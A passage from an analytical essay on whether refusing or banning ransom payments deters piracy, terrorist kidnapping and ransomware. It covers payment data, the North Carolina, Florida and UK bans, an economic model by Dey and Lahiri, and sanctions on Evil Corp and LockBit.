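Crews whose owners had no ransom insurance could wait much longer. Pirates seized the Naham 3, an uninsured fishing boat, in March 2012 and held the surviving crew until October 2016. Lloyd's List's *Marine insurers failing to reimburse ransom payments* warned shipowners in the Gulf of Guinea that even with ordinary marine insurance, they may have to pay a ransom themselves if they have no specific piracy cover. The long captivities support the case for insurance, but an owner who can't afford insurance may also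 have little money for a ransom.

When no ransom came quickly, the Naham 3's captors kept waiting. Kidnappers may do the same under a payment ban if they expect it to fail.

Piracy declined while ransoms were still legal. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013. Shortland calls private armed guards the "game changer", because they made attacking a merchant ship very risky. Navies were also patrolling in those years, so the decline alone doesn't show how much each contributed. But navies later withdrew many of their ships, and as of 2021 the pirates had not returned in force, which suggests the guards mattered more. Hijackings resumed on a smaller scale in late 2023.

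During the crisis, some officials wanted to put the pirates on the UN's list of terrorist groups. According to Shortland, shipowners objected because paying ransoms would then become illegal and they might never see their crews again.

### The case for refusing

In Britain, the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 forbids insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists, but they can still cover ransoms paid to ordinary criminals. The Home Secretary had presented the ban as a clarification, and *Kidnap for Ransom*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that policies already excluded unlawful payments. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a paper for the research organisation RAND, overstates the law's scope by describing it as a ban on selling kidnap insurance.

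The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorists since 1973, although it doesn't prosecute families who pay. Supporters of refusal argue that a ransom rewards kidnapping and pays for weapons. In *Closing the Gap*, Shortland and Keatinge nevertheless called for more evidence linking ransoms to later attacks.

The evidence is better on whether concessions encourage kidnapping. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) compared the effects of past concessions, deaths and violent endings on later hostage-taking, and found that concessions increased kidnappings the most. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) quotes Sandler as later saying that governments are "essentially trading one for one", which is lower than the estimate of two or three further abductions per concession. At that rate, each concession frees one hostage and leads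 terrorists to take another.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares groups of countries that conceded more or less often. It estimates how much terrorists' successful negotiations increased kidnappings, using a statistical model that lets the usual number of kidnappings shift at certain dates. These successes led to 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26–57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

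### What happens to hostages when governments refuse?

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached a different conclusion about deterrence. The think tank collected the cases of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. A country's ransom policy had no clear link to how many of its citizens became hostages, but what happened to those hostages differed greatly with that policy.

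| | United States | United Kingdom | Rest of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approach | Refuse | Refuse | Several governments reportedly pay |
| Cases that ended in a concession, 2001–2013 (Brandt and colleagues) | 10.7% | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Hostages taken since 2001 (New America) | 225 | 137 | Italy 148, France 143 |
| Hostages of jihadist groups who went free (New America) | 25% | 33% | 81% |

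*Held Hostage* (2015), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages, compared with 12% of those from other Western countries.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a country loses more of its own citizens by refusing ransoms than by paying them. Suppose jihadists take 100 citizens of a country that pays, and 19 don't go free, which is the EU rate. If the country refused and 75% didn't go free, which is the American rate, kidnappings would have to fall by three-quarters, to about 25, to keep the number who don't go free at 19. The highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, 87% more kidnappings after concessions, implies that refusal prevents about 47%.

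This calculation leaves out anyone who dies in attacks that ransoms help to fund. It also assumes that government policy explains the whole difference in hostages' fates, which is unlikely.

### Selection problems on both sides

A simple count of hostages can hide the deterrent effect of refusing ransoms. Americans work and travel almost everywhere, and many terrorists see the United States as their main enemy, so they might have kidnapped far more than 225 Americans if the US government had paid. To detect the effect, researchers would need to know how many Americans, French and Italians were within the kidnappers' reach.

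Geography can also make concessions look more harmful than they are. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers often operated in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Kidnappings of French citizens could rise there because the group was expanding, even if ransoms had no effect. A strong group may also be better at both extracting concessions and taking more hostages. Jenkins found little evidence that kidnappers choose victims by nationality, and some may not learn a victim's nationality until after the abduction.

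Governments' policies on hostages are also hard to measure. In the 1980s the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, despite promising not to make concessions. Other governments and private parties have paid to free Americans, so kidnappers may expect money for an American hostage whatever Washington announces. They may also want publicity more than money. START's *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012), a review of research on violent extremist organisations, found the evidence inconclusive.

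Comparisons of hostages' fates have their own bias. Jihadists fighting American and British forces had reasons unrelated to ransoms for killing American and British hostages. Hostages' fates also depend heavily on who holds them. Jenkins reports that jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6%.

ISIS freed 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held hostage in Syria, while all four Americans died, three of them murdered. Because the same group held them all, the difference is harder to attribute to the captor, though ISIS may have hated Americans more.

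Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in the New America database occurred after the French government became less willing to pay ransoms in 2010. But France also began attempting more rescues, and at least five hostages died in rescue attempts or in retaliation for actual or threatened raids. The figures therefore can't show how many deaths resulted from the refusal to pay.

According to Shortland, if terrorists hold a Briton whose government won't pay and a Dane whose family or government might, killing the Briton can double or triple the ransom for the Dane. Such a killing earns money only if somebody will still pay for another hostage, so the death rate among American hostages may overstate the danger of refusing ransoms if all governments did so.

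Partial refusal can also shift kidnapping to other targets. Argentina's government took a hard line against kidnappers in the early 1970s, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. According to Jenkins, their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The kidnappings continued until the military destroyed the guerrilla groups in a brutal campaign against all opposition.

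A ban that also stopped the companies from paying might have hurt the guerrillas badly. In neighbouring Uruguay, Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentine guerrillas could get at least that much from a single kidnapping. But a ban is hard to enforce, as Italy found. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs reduces kidnapping most. American families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, often with the FBI's help, yet such kidnappings are rare because the police usually catch the offenders.

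### Why cyber insurers have had less control

Ransomware insurers, like those at Lloyd's, want to keep their losses down, but RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* found that they had struggled to agree on minimum security standards and had no consensus on how best to negotiate ransoms. For the report, Shortland and two colleagues brought together 25 specialists in kidnapping and ransomware, who agreed that the procedures for kidnappings could not serve as a blueprint for ransomware.

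One reason is that a small group of specialist underwriters sells kidnap insurance. By contrast, Shortland explains in The International Risk Podcast's *Inside the Ransomware Economy* (2026) that insurers around the world developed cyber cover for many kinds of online trouble, when ransomware was only a tiny part of the problem. Each insurer tried to minimise its own losses. If rebuilding a client's systems would cost three times as much as the ransom, the insurer saved money by paying, even though the payment encouraged attacks on other companies.

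Insurers also paid without question while ransoms were small, according to King's College London. Demands then kept growing. *Insurance and enterprise*, a study based on interviews with industry insiders, found that insurers became good at limiting liabilities and restoring systems quickly, but largely left security decisions to clients. A kidnap insurer would have insisted that clients follow security advice first.

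Bargaining slowly is also harder with ransomware gangs than with kidnappers. Delay is expensive for kidnappers, but a ransomware gang spends little while it waits, and the victim may lose money every hour. The gang can also read the victim's accounts, and sometimes its insurance certificate, before making a demand, which makes it hard for the victim to claim it can't pay.

Insurers are in a weaker position with stolen data than with kidnapping. A kidnapper who releases a hostage has nothing left to sell, but a gang can return files and keep a copy. Although an insurer can check that a hostage is alive and later that they are home, it has no way to confirm that every copy of a database is gone.

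Insurers and other researchers dispute parts of this criticism. A later RUSI study, reported by SecurityWeek, concluded that people had exaggerated how often gangs deliberately target insured organisations. But it found that gangs use stolen insurance policies to justify higher demands, which secrecy prevents in kidnapping. *Ransomware* (Pain and Noordhoek, 2022), a report for an insurance industry association, called a payment ban blunt and potentially ineffective.

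Cyber insurers have some of the power that Lloyd's has. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* examined 480 partnerships between 24 insurers and the firms that help victims recover from attacks. The insurers chose the firms, agreed prices in advance and stopped sending work to those that performed badly. This gives them control over the recovery business, but it doesn't stop one insurer from paying a ransom that raises the next victim's ransom.

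Clients have since become more resilient, and in the 2026 interview Shortland says that about three-quarters of breached organisations now refuse to pay. But Shortland worries that criminals using AI will find weaknesses faster than local councils and water companies can fix them. AI may also weaken the insurers' main method, which is to bargain a ransom down to the criminals' costs. This can make kidnapping unattractive because guards, hiding places and accomplices are expensive. If an AI model carries out most of a ransomware attack, even a ransom of a few thousand dollars could leave a profit.

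## What do ransomware gangs do when fewer victims pay?

Insurers try to keep ransoms small, but some governments have banned certain victims from paying at all. In 2022 North Carolina became the first US state to ban its public bodies from paying ransomware gangs. Florida followed within months. StateScoop's *Time will tell if states' ransomware payment bans curb threat* reports that several Florida cities had paid six-figure ransoms.

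### The bans in North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina's ban covers state agencies, cities, counties, school districts, community colleges and the state university. JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard* explains that the law also forbids them to communicate with attackers, so they must consult the state's technology department instead. Florida's law covers state agencies, counties and municipalities. Mondaq's *Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms* notes that the law seems to leave out school districts and universities, and doesn't appear to stop victims from talking to a gang to learn what it stole or to delay a leak.

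North Carolina's law bars counties from paying ransoms for encrypted data, but CPO Magazine found it unclear whether the law also covers gangs that steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything. Such a gang might still be able to get a county to pay to keep its files private.

Researchers could test these bans by comparing attacks on North Carolina's public bodies with attacks on similar bodies in a state without a ban, before and after 2022. Florida allows an even closer comparison, because a county there is barred from paying but its school district apparently isn't. The best-known assessment, *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024), reports no clear decrease in attacks on governments that forbid themselves to pay. The co-chairs of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group convened by an American think tank, the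 Institute for Security and Technology, wrote the memo. It has no comparison group, so attacks might have risen faster without the bans.

Displaced attacks would also be hard to detect. If gangs moved from North Carolina's counties to its private companies, the state might not notice, because it encourages companies to report attacks but doesn't require them to, according to Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms*. A gang that attacks organisations all over the world may also never hear that one state's counties can't pay. Even a good study that found no effect in North Carolina would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of a national ban.

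### Britain's plan

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced a much wider ban that would cover the public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and operators of critical national infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban was not yet law when it was announced. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), ministers planned to give more details in a National Cyber Action Plan later that month and put the measures into the National Security Bill.

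The UK's planned ban on ransomware payments reportedly closes the gap in North Carolina's law. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also apply to data-only extortion and that organisations that break it will face fines.

Under the UK government's new plan, medium and large organisations will have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and report again after 28 days. Victims outside the sectors banned from paying ransoms will disclose a payment only after making it. The government appears to have dropped an earlier proposal that would have required these victims to tell officials before paying, so that it could block payments to gangs under sanctions (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

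The government will tell companies whether they count as critical infrastructure, but it won't publish the full list. Any gang can recognise a hospital or a school, but it may not know that the government has privately classed a software supplier as critical. It would then learn only after the attack that the supplier is banned from paying. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which organisations it covers, a government spokesperson did not respond.

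The ban could still lower what gangs expect to earn from the average British company. If it stops one in five potential targets from paying, and the others pay as often as before, an average attack brings in a fifth less. That may not matter much to the gangs, because most attackers look for any weakly defended network instead of choosing a country. Some participants at a 2025 RUSI workshop described by Zorz made this point, and added that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total.

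### How far have payments fallen?

Much larger changes have happened without a ban. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traces ransoms through public records of cryptocurrency transfers. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, analyses reports of suspicious payments from banks and other financial businesses. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, publishes figures from its own cases, most recently in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

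| | Total ransoms | Share of victims who paid | Median ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, 2024 | $734 million, down from $1.1 billion | Not measured | $155,257, down from $175,000 |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | $820 million, down 8% | 28% | $59,556, up from $12,738 |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Not measured | Just over 20% | $400,000, up 167% in three months |

The 8% fall in 2025 may disappear, because Chainalysis keeps identifying more ransom payments after it publishes a total. Its figure for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million in a year, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. Its first estimate for 2025 was slightly higher than its first estimate for 2024.

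Other sources also report that most victims now refuse to pay. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites a Verizon report in which 69% of victims didn't pay, and cases handled by the security company GuidePoint in which fewer than 21% did. The size of the fall is less certain. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates for earlier years as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. A drop from 63.8% to 28% in one year would be extraordinary, and Chainalysis says only that the rate "potentially" reached a record low.

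The median ransom rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Gangs may be getting more money from each remaining victim, but the median also rises if people who would have paid small ransoms stop paying. This is the selection effect again, with victims dropping out instead of offenders. Suppose five victims pay $8,000, $10,000, $13,000, $60,000 and $200,000, for a median of $13,000. If the two who paid least refuse the next year, the median rises to $60,000 although nobody has paid more.

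The sources disagree on whether the typical ransom is growing. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 people whose organisations had suffered an attack, found that the median demand and median payment both fell.

Police action explains part of the fall in revenue. FinCEN notes that the drop in 2024 followed operations against two of the largest gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit. Victims have also become better at restoring their systems, and many have learned that paying a gang not to publish stolen data gets them very little. Victims who pay still have to notify regulators and the people whose data the gang took, and they can't check that the gang deleted its copies. In 2026, somebody leaked Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

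### Why victim counts mislead

In 2025, gangs named 50% more victims on leak sites, the web pages where they threaten to publish victims' data. These sites mainly list victims who didn't pay, so the count can rise when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. The increase would be strong evidence that refusing to pay makes matters worse only if gangs had responded to lower earnings by attacking 50% more organisations.

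Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations and their leak sites list every one that refuses to pay. If 60% pay, the sites list 400 names. If only 28% pay, they list 720, an 80% increase from the same number of attacks.

Correcting for this with the payment rate doesn't seem reliable. According to the Chainalysis rates, the share of victims who refused to pay rose from about 36% in 2024 to 72% in 2025, which would have doubled the number of listings if attacks had stayed the same. Listings rose by only 50%, which would mean attacks fell by about a quarter. But Chainalysis links the record-low payment rate to the increase in listings, so the two figures don't seem to be independent. If gangs posted a thousand false claims, attacks would seem to rise and the payment rate would seem to fall.

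Ransomware gangs' lists of victims include enough false claims to matter. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted the names of old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. A listing also doesn't prove that the victim refused to pay.

FinCEN's figures have the opposite problem. Only 176 of the 7,395 reports it analysed concern victims who didn't pay. In the example above, a count of paying victims would fall from 600 to 280, which would look like a collapse in ransomware. FinCEN counted 1,512 incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024. Because fewer victims were paying, the number of attacks could have risen even though this count stayed almost flat.

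Britain's reporting rule could help, because it covers attacks on medium and large organisations whether or not they pay. Comparing the number of attacks before and after the ban would be much more informative than leak sites, provided organisations report honestly and the government starts counting early enough.

Even if attacks have increased, falling payments may not be the reason, because attacks have also become cheaper. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access to ransomware gangs. According to figures that the firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis, the average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of automation and AI-assisted tools. At that price, one median ransom would buy access to 135 networks. Access to the most valuable networks costs far more, and gangs have other expenses. They have also lost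 some income, but a 28% payment rate can clearly still leave them a lot of profit.

### Stealing data without encrypting it

Data-only extortion is the best-documented change in tactics. Silent Ransom Group has largely abandoned encryption. It tricks employees into giving it access, copies files from their employers' online storage, and demands money not to publish them. Coveware warned senior partners at American law firms that such groups were studying their online profiles to prepare convincing calls and emails.

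The history of CL0P, a gang that helped to invent extortion by data theft, doesn't fit well with the idea that gangs moved to this method because victims stopped paying for decryption keys. CL0P buys a secret flaw in software that many organisations use to store or send files, steals data from as many of them as possible, and then extorts each one. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how often CL0P's victims paid. The last column of the table multiplies the estimates.

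| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases | Unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest of the five | Unknown |

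CL0P started in 2021, when many victims still paid and stolen data was a powerful threat. Encryption also takes more work than theft, so a gang might stop encrypting even if payment rates never changed. A low payment rate doesn't necessarily stop this kind of crime. In the MOVEit campaign, far more victims refused to pay than in the earlier campaigns, but CL0P attacked so many organisations that the number who paid probably rose.

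Data-only extortion usually harms an organisation less than encryption does, because disruption can cost far more than any ransom. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production lines in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) in damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. But customers and patients whose records are stolen may be no better off if the gang doesn't also encrypt the organisation's systems. A breach at the dialysis company DaVita exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients.

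If victims refuse to pay to keep stolen data private but still pay to restore their systems, gangs have a reason to return to encryption. Coveware predicted such a return in February 2026. In October it reported that its cases had moved further towards pure data theft, but it still expected that some groups might go back to disrupting systems. Sophos, by contrast, found that encryption was becoming more common among the organisations it surveyed. Both findings could be true, because Coveware's clients and Sophos's respondents are different groups.

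A gang that returned to encryption because stealing data no longer made enough money would be switching to a more disruptive crime. A ban only on payments for stolen data would encourage this kind of escalation. A ban only on payments for encrypted data, as North Carolina's may be, would instead push gangs towards data theft.

### Pressure on customers, patients and executives

Arete offers the most direct evidence that lower payments have made some gangs more aggressive. It told Chainalysis that some groups had responded to the decline by contacting employees and even customers of the organisations they attacked. Others had begun studying stolen files to make more specific threats about the harm publication would cause. Arete sees many negotiations, but it gave no figures, so its account doesn't show how common these tactics are or whether they work.

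Banning an organisation from paying wouldn't stop a gang from demanding money directly from the organisation's customers. But Arete seems to describe pressure applied during negotiations with the organisation, which a complete ban should reduce.

Some extortionists threaten people's physical safety. Coveware mentions "swatting" attacks on executives, in which someone makes a false emergency call so that armed police rush to the executive's home. This is worse than encrypting files because police or residents can get hurt. Coveware says that talking to a gang at all risks such harassment, and gives this as one reason not to reply. It doesn't say how many executives gangs have swatted or whether swatting increased because fewer companies paid.

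Some of the people who use such tactics may want more than money. ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, which Chainalysis blames for the 2025 attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer, draw on a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking hackers. Some of them also want notoriety, which a famous victim brings even if it never pays. A payment ban would therefore take away less of their reward than it would from a gang that works only for profit. Most groups that attack Britain with ransomware, however, are financially motivated and based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office.

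### Hospitals

Gangs have a financial reason to attack hospitals, which can't send their patients away for a month while they rebuild their computers. From 2022 to 2024, FinCEN received reports of 389 ransomware incidents in healthcare, with payments of about $305 million. That is about $785,000 per incident, compared with $500,000 for all industries.

This doesn't show that gangs turned to hospitals because other victims stopped paying. FinCEN's healthcare figures combine the three years, so they don't show changes over time. Financial companies paid even more per incident, about $846,000, though they weren't paying to save lives.

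The leak sites don't show a clear shift towards essential services either. In the United States, claimed victims in critical infrastructure, supply chains and government rose by 45% to 56% in 2025, close to the worldwide rise of 50%. If many gangs were moving to these sectors, claimed victims there should have risen by well above the average. Chainalysis concludes that gangs mostly attack whatever they find exposed.

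Corsin Camichel, who founded the tracking service eCrime.ch, sees a different change, with gangs moving from a few large companies to many small and medium ones, which they assume pay faster. This shifts attacks to new targets but doesn't necessarily escalate the harm, since a small company's collapse usually affects fewer people than an attack on a carmaker. Sophos found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees are falling further behind larger ones at stopping attackers before they encrypt anything.

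### Destroying a victim's network

*Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won't Help*, an article on Ransomware.org, predicts that gangs will steal as much data as they can from local governments that can't pay and, if these still don't pay, destroy as much of their networks as possible. It says gangs would do the same to any victim that announced it wouldn't pay, but it gives no data from North Carolina.

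Such destruction could still help a gang's reputation, because North Carolina's ban leaves nearly all of the gang's other victims free to pay. But a frightening reputation is more useful to large gangs than to small ones, and the trade has split into smaller groups. In the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases, and some extortionists worked alone.

High recovery costs after a victim refuses to pay don't show that the attackers retaliated. Dey and Lahiri (2021), in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, cite the city of Atlanta, which refused to pay a $51,000 ransom in 2018 and spent $17 million rebuilding its systems. The attackers may have done nothing further after the refusal. Encryption alone can cause losses on this scale, and a city may also count replacing old equipment after an attack as a recovery cost.

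### Should governments ban ransoms?

In January 2024, the security company Emsisoft called for a complete ban on ransom payments in the United States. Its researchers argued that the country could "stop ransom payments now, and stop ransomware now" (Livesay, 2024, *Security firm argues for banning ransom payments in U.S*). An American ban would cost gangs much more than a British one, because leak sites name more victims in the United States than in any other country. But gangs could still extort victims in other countries, and American victims facing ruin might pay in secret.

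A ban also saves time during an attack. A North Carolina official told The Record (*An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*) that the law takes the decision "off the table", so the state's response team can concentrate on recovery. According to Ransomware.org, North Carolina went too far by also forbidding communication, since negotiators can learn useful information about a gang without paying. A state could address this objection by banning only payment, as Florida does.

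Daniel and colleagues accept that a ban on payments could eventually reduce crime, because gangs work for profit. They opposed one in April 2024 because they thought most organisations couldn't yet survive without the option to pay. They worried most about hospitals, schools and local governments. Most victims now refuse to pay and evidently survive, but that doesn't show a ban would be safe for the minority who still pay, because they may be the ones who can't recover any other way.

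The co-chairs also feared that a strict ban would lead victims to hide payments from investigators. This risk is serious for private companies but smaller for a council, whose officials would have to hide a large payment from auditors, and for any victim that relies on a bank and a professional negotiator. Mandatory reporting can help, although a company that has paid illegally has a strong reason not to report the attack.

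If a government bans ransom payments but exempts hospitals, gangs have more reason to attack hospitals. If it exempts nobody, gangs may attack an essential service to test whether the government will give in. Daniel and colleagues propose a fund to help victims recover, which would make it easier for a government to keep the ban in place. The fund would have to pay out within days, because a hospital can't wait through a normal grant process.

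They would consider a ban only after progress on 16 milestones, which they expected to take several years. The milestones include minimum security standards for critical infrastructure, the recovery fund, stricter control of cryptocurrency exchanges and compulsory reporting. They also suggested that a government could start with public bodies, if only to keep taxpayers' money from going to criminals. Britain has chosen to start there. But the £90 million of support it announced alongside the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will still be free to pay. Hospitals and councils will need help more, because they won't be allowed to pay.

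### When a ban helps in theory

Every ransom makes the next attack more attractive, but the victim who pays bears only part of that cost. Economists call such a cost to other people an externality. Dey and Lahiri built a model of it with two firms. Whenever gangs attack a firm, it can pay the ransom or refuse and suffer a larger loss. The chance of an attack in the next period depends on how many firms have just paid:

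chance of attack = β × (1 + α × number of firms that paid)

Here β is the chance of an attack if neither firm pays, and α measures how much each payment encourages the attackers. If β is 10% and α is 2, the chance is 30% when one firm pays and 50% when both do. Suppose also that the ransom is $100,000 and that the firms value a cost in the next period at 90% of the same cost today. The effect of a ban on payments then depends on how much a firm loses by refusing to pay.

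| Loss from refusing | What the firms do without a ban | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $122,000 | Both refuse | None |
| $122,000–$128,000 | One pays and the other refuses | Total costs fall, but the firm that would have paid loses |
| $128,000–$156,000 | Both pay | Both firms gain |
| More than $156,000 | Both pay | Both firms lose |

Between $128,000 and $156,000, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by paying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither paid, so a ban on paying helps them both. Above $156,000, refusing costs more than the lower risk of future attacks saves. With more firms, a ban helps over a wider range, because each payment endangers more people.

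Dey and Lahiri first suggested that taxing ransoms or compensating firms that refuse could discourage payment without a ban. This works if the ransom is fixed. But in *Extortionality in Ransomware Attacks* (2025), they let attackers choose how much to demand and found that a tax or subsidy can make victims more likely to pay. For example, if the government covers part of the loss from refusing, attackers can lower their demand until more firms find it worth paying. When attackers set the ransom in the model, a complete ban always lowers the firms' total costs.

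The conclusion changes again if some firms would lose much more than others and attackers can't adjust the ransom to each. In the online supplement to *Extortionality in Ransomware Attacks*, Dey and Lahiri suggest that a partial ban exempting the firms with larger losses might then be better. They assume that gangs don't seek out exempt firms, but Daniel and colleagues expect that gangs would.

The model also leaves out escalation, since the cost of refusing to pay is the same with or without a ban. In the two-firm example, a ban helps if refusing costs $150,000, but it would leave both firms worse off if gangs responded by doing just $10,000 more damage in each attack. However, the model assumes that the chance of an attack never falls below 10%, even if nobody pays. If half the attackers quit and the chance fell to 5%, a ban would help as long as refusing cost less than about $312,000.

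## Do sanctions stop criminal and armed groups or push them into other crimes?

Sanctions target particular attackers, unlike payment bans, which restrict certain victims. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes a list of people, groups and companies that Americans must not do business with. If a ransomware gang is on the list, paying it is illegal even for a company that no payment ban covers.

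OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) warns that a victim that pays a ransom can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know the gang was under sanctions. OFAC is more lenient with victims that promptly report the attack to the police, which gives them a reason not to hide a payment. Inside Privacy's *OFAC Issues Updated Guidance on Ransomware Payments* notes that the warning is also addressed to banks, cyber insurers and the firms that help victims recover. Most victims can't pay without one of these businesses, so a cautious bank can stop a payment the victim is willing to make.

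OFAC can also target the services that criminals use to turn cryptocurrency into cash. In September 2021 it sanctioned SUEX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had handled money for ransomware gangs, according to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Issues Updated Advisory on Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021).

Sanctions on a gang work only if someone can tell which gang carried out the attack. Gangs choose the names on their ransom notes and can change them.

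### Evil Corp

Evil Corp is a Russian group best known for Dridex, malware that steals passwords for online banking. The Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russia-based cybercrime group Evil Corp* puts the resulting thefts at more than $100 million. The US Treasury sanctioned the group in December 2019. At the same time, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp*, prosecutors charged two members, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to the leader's capture or conviction, and the Treasury published technical details that help banks detect Dridex. Any later fall in Evil Corp's income could be due to these measures as well as the sanctions.

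Evil Corp was then using ransomware called BitPaymer. In 2020 it switched to a new program, WastedLocker, and later to others such as Hades and PhoenixLocker. A victim who recognised BitPaymer might have refused to pay, but an unfamiliar name gave victims and their insurers less reason to suspect a sanctioned group.

Some members eventually became affiliates of another gang, LockBit, which rented its ransomware to other criminals and typically kept a fifth of each ransom. Many unrelated criminals used LockBit, so a victim couldn't tell from the ransom note that Evil Corp was involved. In October 2024, the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* named Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, the right-hand man of Evil Corp's leader, as a LockBit affiliate. Britain put 16 members on its own sanctions list, and the United States and Australia also imposed sanctions.

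This is tactical displacement, because Evil Corp was still encrypting files for ransom and there is no clear sign that each attack did more harm than before. The group was already using BitPaymer ransomware before 2019, so the listing didn't push it into ransomware from bank fraud. A British government press release, *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang*, accuses Evil Corp of trying to compromise health, government and public-sector institutions. But the accusation isn't limited to the years after 2019, so it isn't evidence that sanctions drove the group to attack hospitals.

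The sanctions may still have made Evil Corp less dangerous. Information Security Buzz reports that James Babbage, a director general at the National Crime Agency, said the group had changed its tactics since the sanctions and was less able to operate. This is plausible, because writing new ransomware takes work, renting it costs a share of every ransom, and a gang with a new name has no reputation for returning files. But Babbage's agency helped coordinate the measures, so his assessment may not be impartial. Comparing Evil Corp's income before and after 2019 would be a better test, but this is difficult because the group collected later ransoms under other names.

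### LockBit

LockBit was a much larger target. It accounted for about a quarter of the victims named on ransomware leak sites in 2023, according to SecurityBrief UK, and US prosecutors say its affiliates extorted at least $500 million. In February 2024 an international police operation, Cronos, took down much of its infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Evil Corp's LockBit Ties Exposed in Latest Phase of Operation Cronos* recounts. The US Treasury sanctioned two affiliates at the same time. In May the United States, Britain and Australia identified Dmitry Khoroshev as LockBit's leader and imposed sanctions on him.

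The LockBit takedown came eleven weeks before the group's leader, Khoroshev, was sanctioned, which helps to separate the effects of the two. When the National Crime Agency announced the sanctions, it said that active affiliates had already fallen from 194 to 69, and monthly LockBit attacks in Britain by 73%. The sanctions on Khoroshev can't explain these earlier falls. Previous sanctions on two affiliates might have contributed, but they covered only two of the 194.

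Exposure probably mattered more. The police found that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted, and they published this finding on LockBit's seized website. They also published affiliates' usernames and warned those who tried to log in that the police had their details. This gave victims a reason not to pay and affiliates a reason to leave, without making any payment illegal.

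The sanctions on Khoroshev may have added to the damage. Because he took a share of the ransoms, any American company that paid a LockBit affiliate now risked breaking the law. Chainalysis estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. But affiliates and victims were already losing confidence in the gang, so we can't tell from that estimate how much of the fall was due to sanctions.

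The sanctions could also have deterred payments to criminals who were not on any list, which would be a diffusion of benefits. Once the authorities had shown that a senior member of Evil Corp was using LockBit, a victim of any other LockBit affiliate had to worry that the ransom might go to Evil Corp. That worry also gives ordinary affiliates a reason to avoid working with anyone under sanctions.

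The number of LockBit affiliates fell from 194 to 69, but the gang survived and released a new version of its ransomware in 2025. Some former affiliates rented ransomware from rival gangs instead, though it is unclear how many of the 125 did so, how many quit and how many took up worse crimes. Total ransom payments fell in 2024, which suggests that rivals did not immediately replace everything LockBit had earned.

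### Did trade sanctions turn North Korea to theft?

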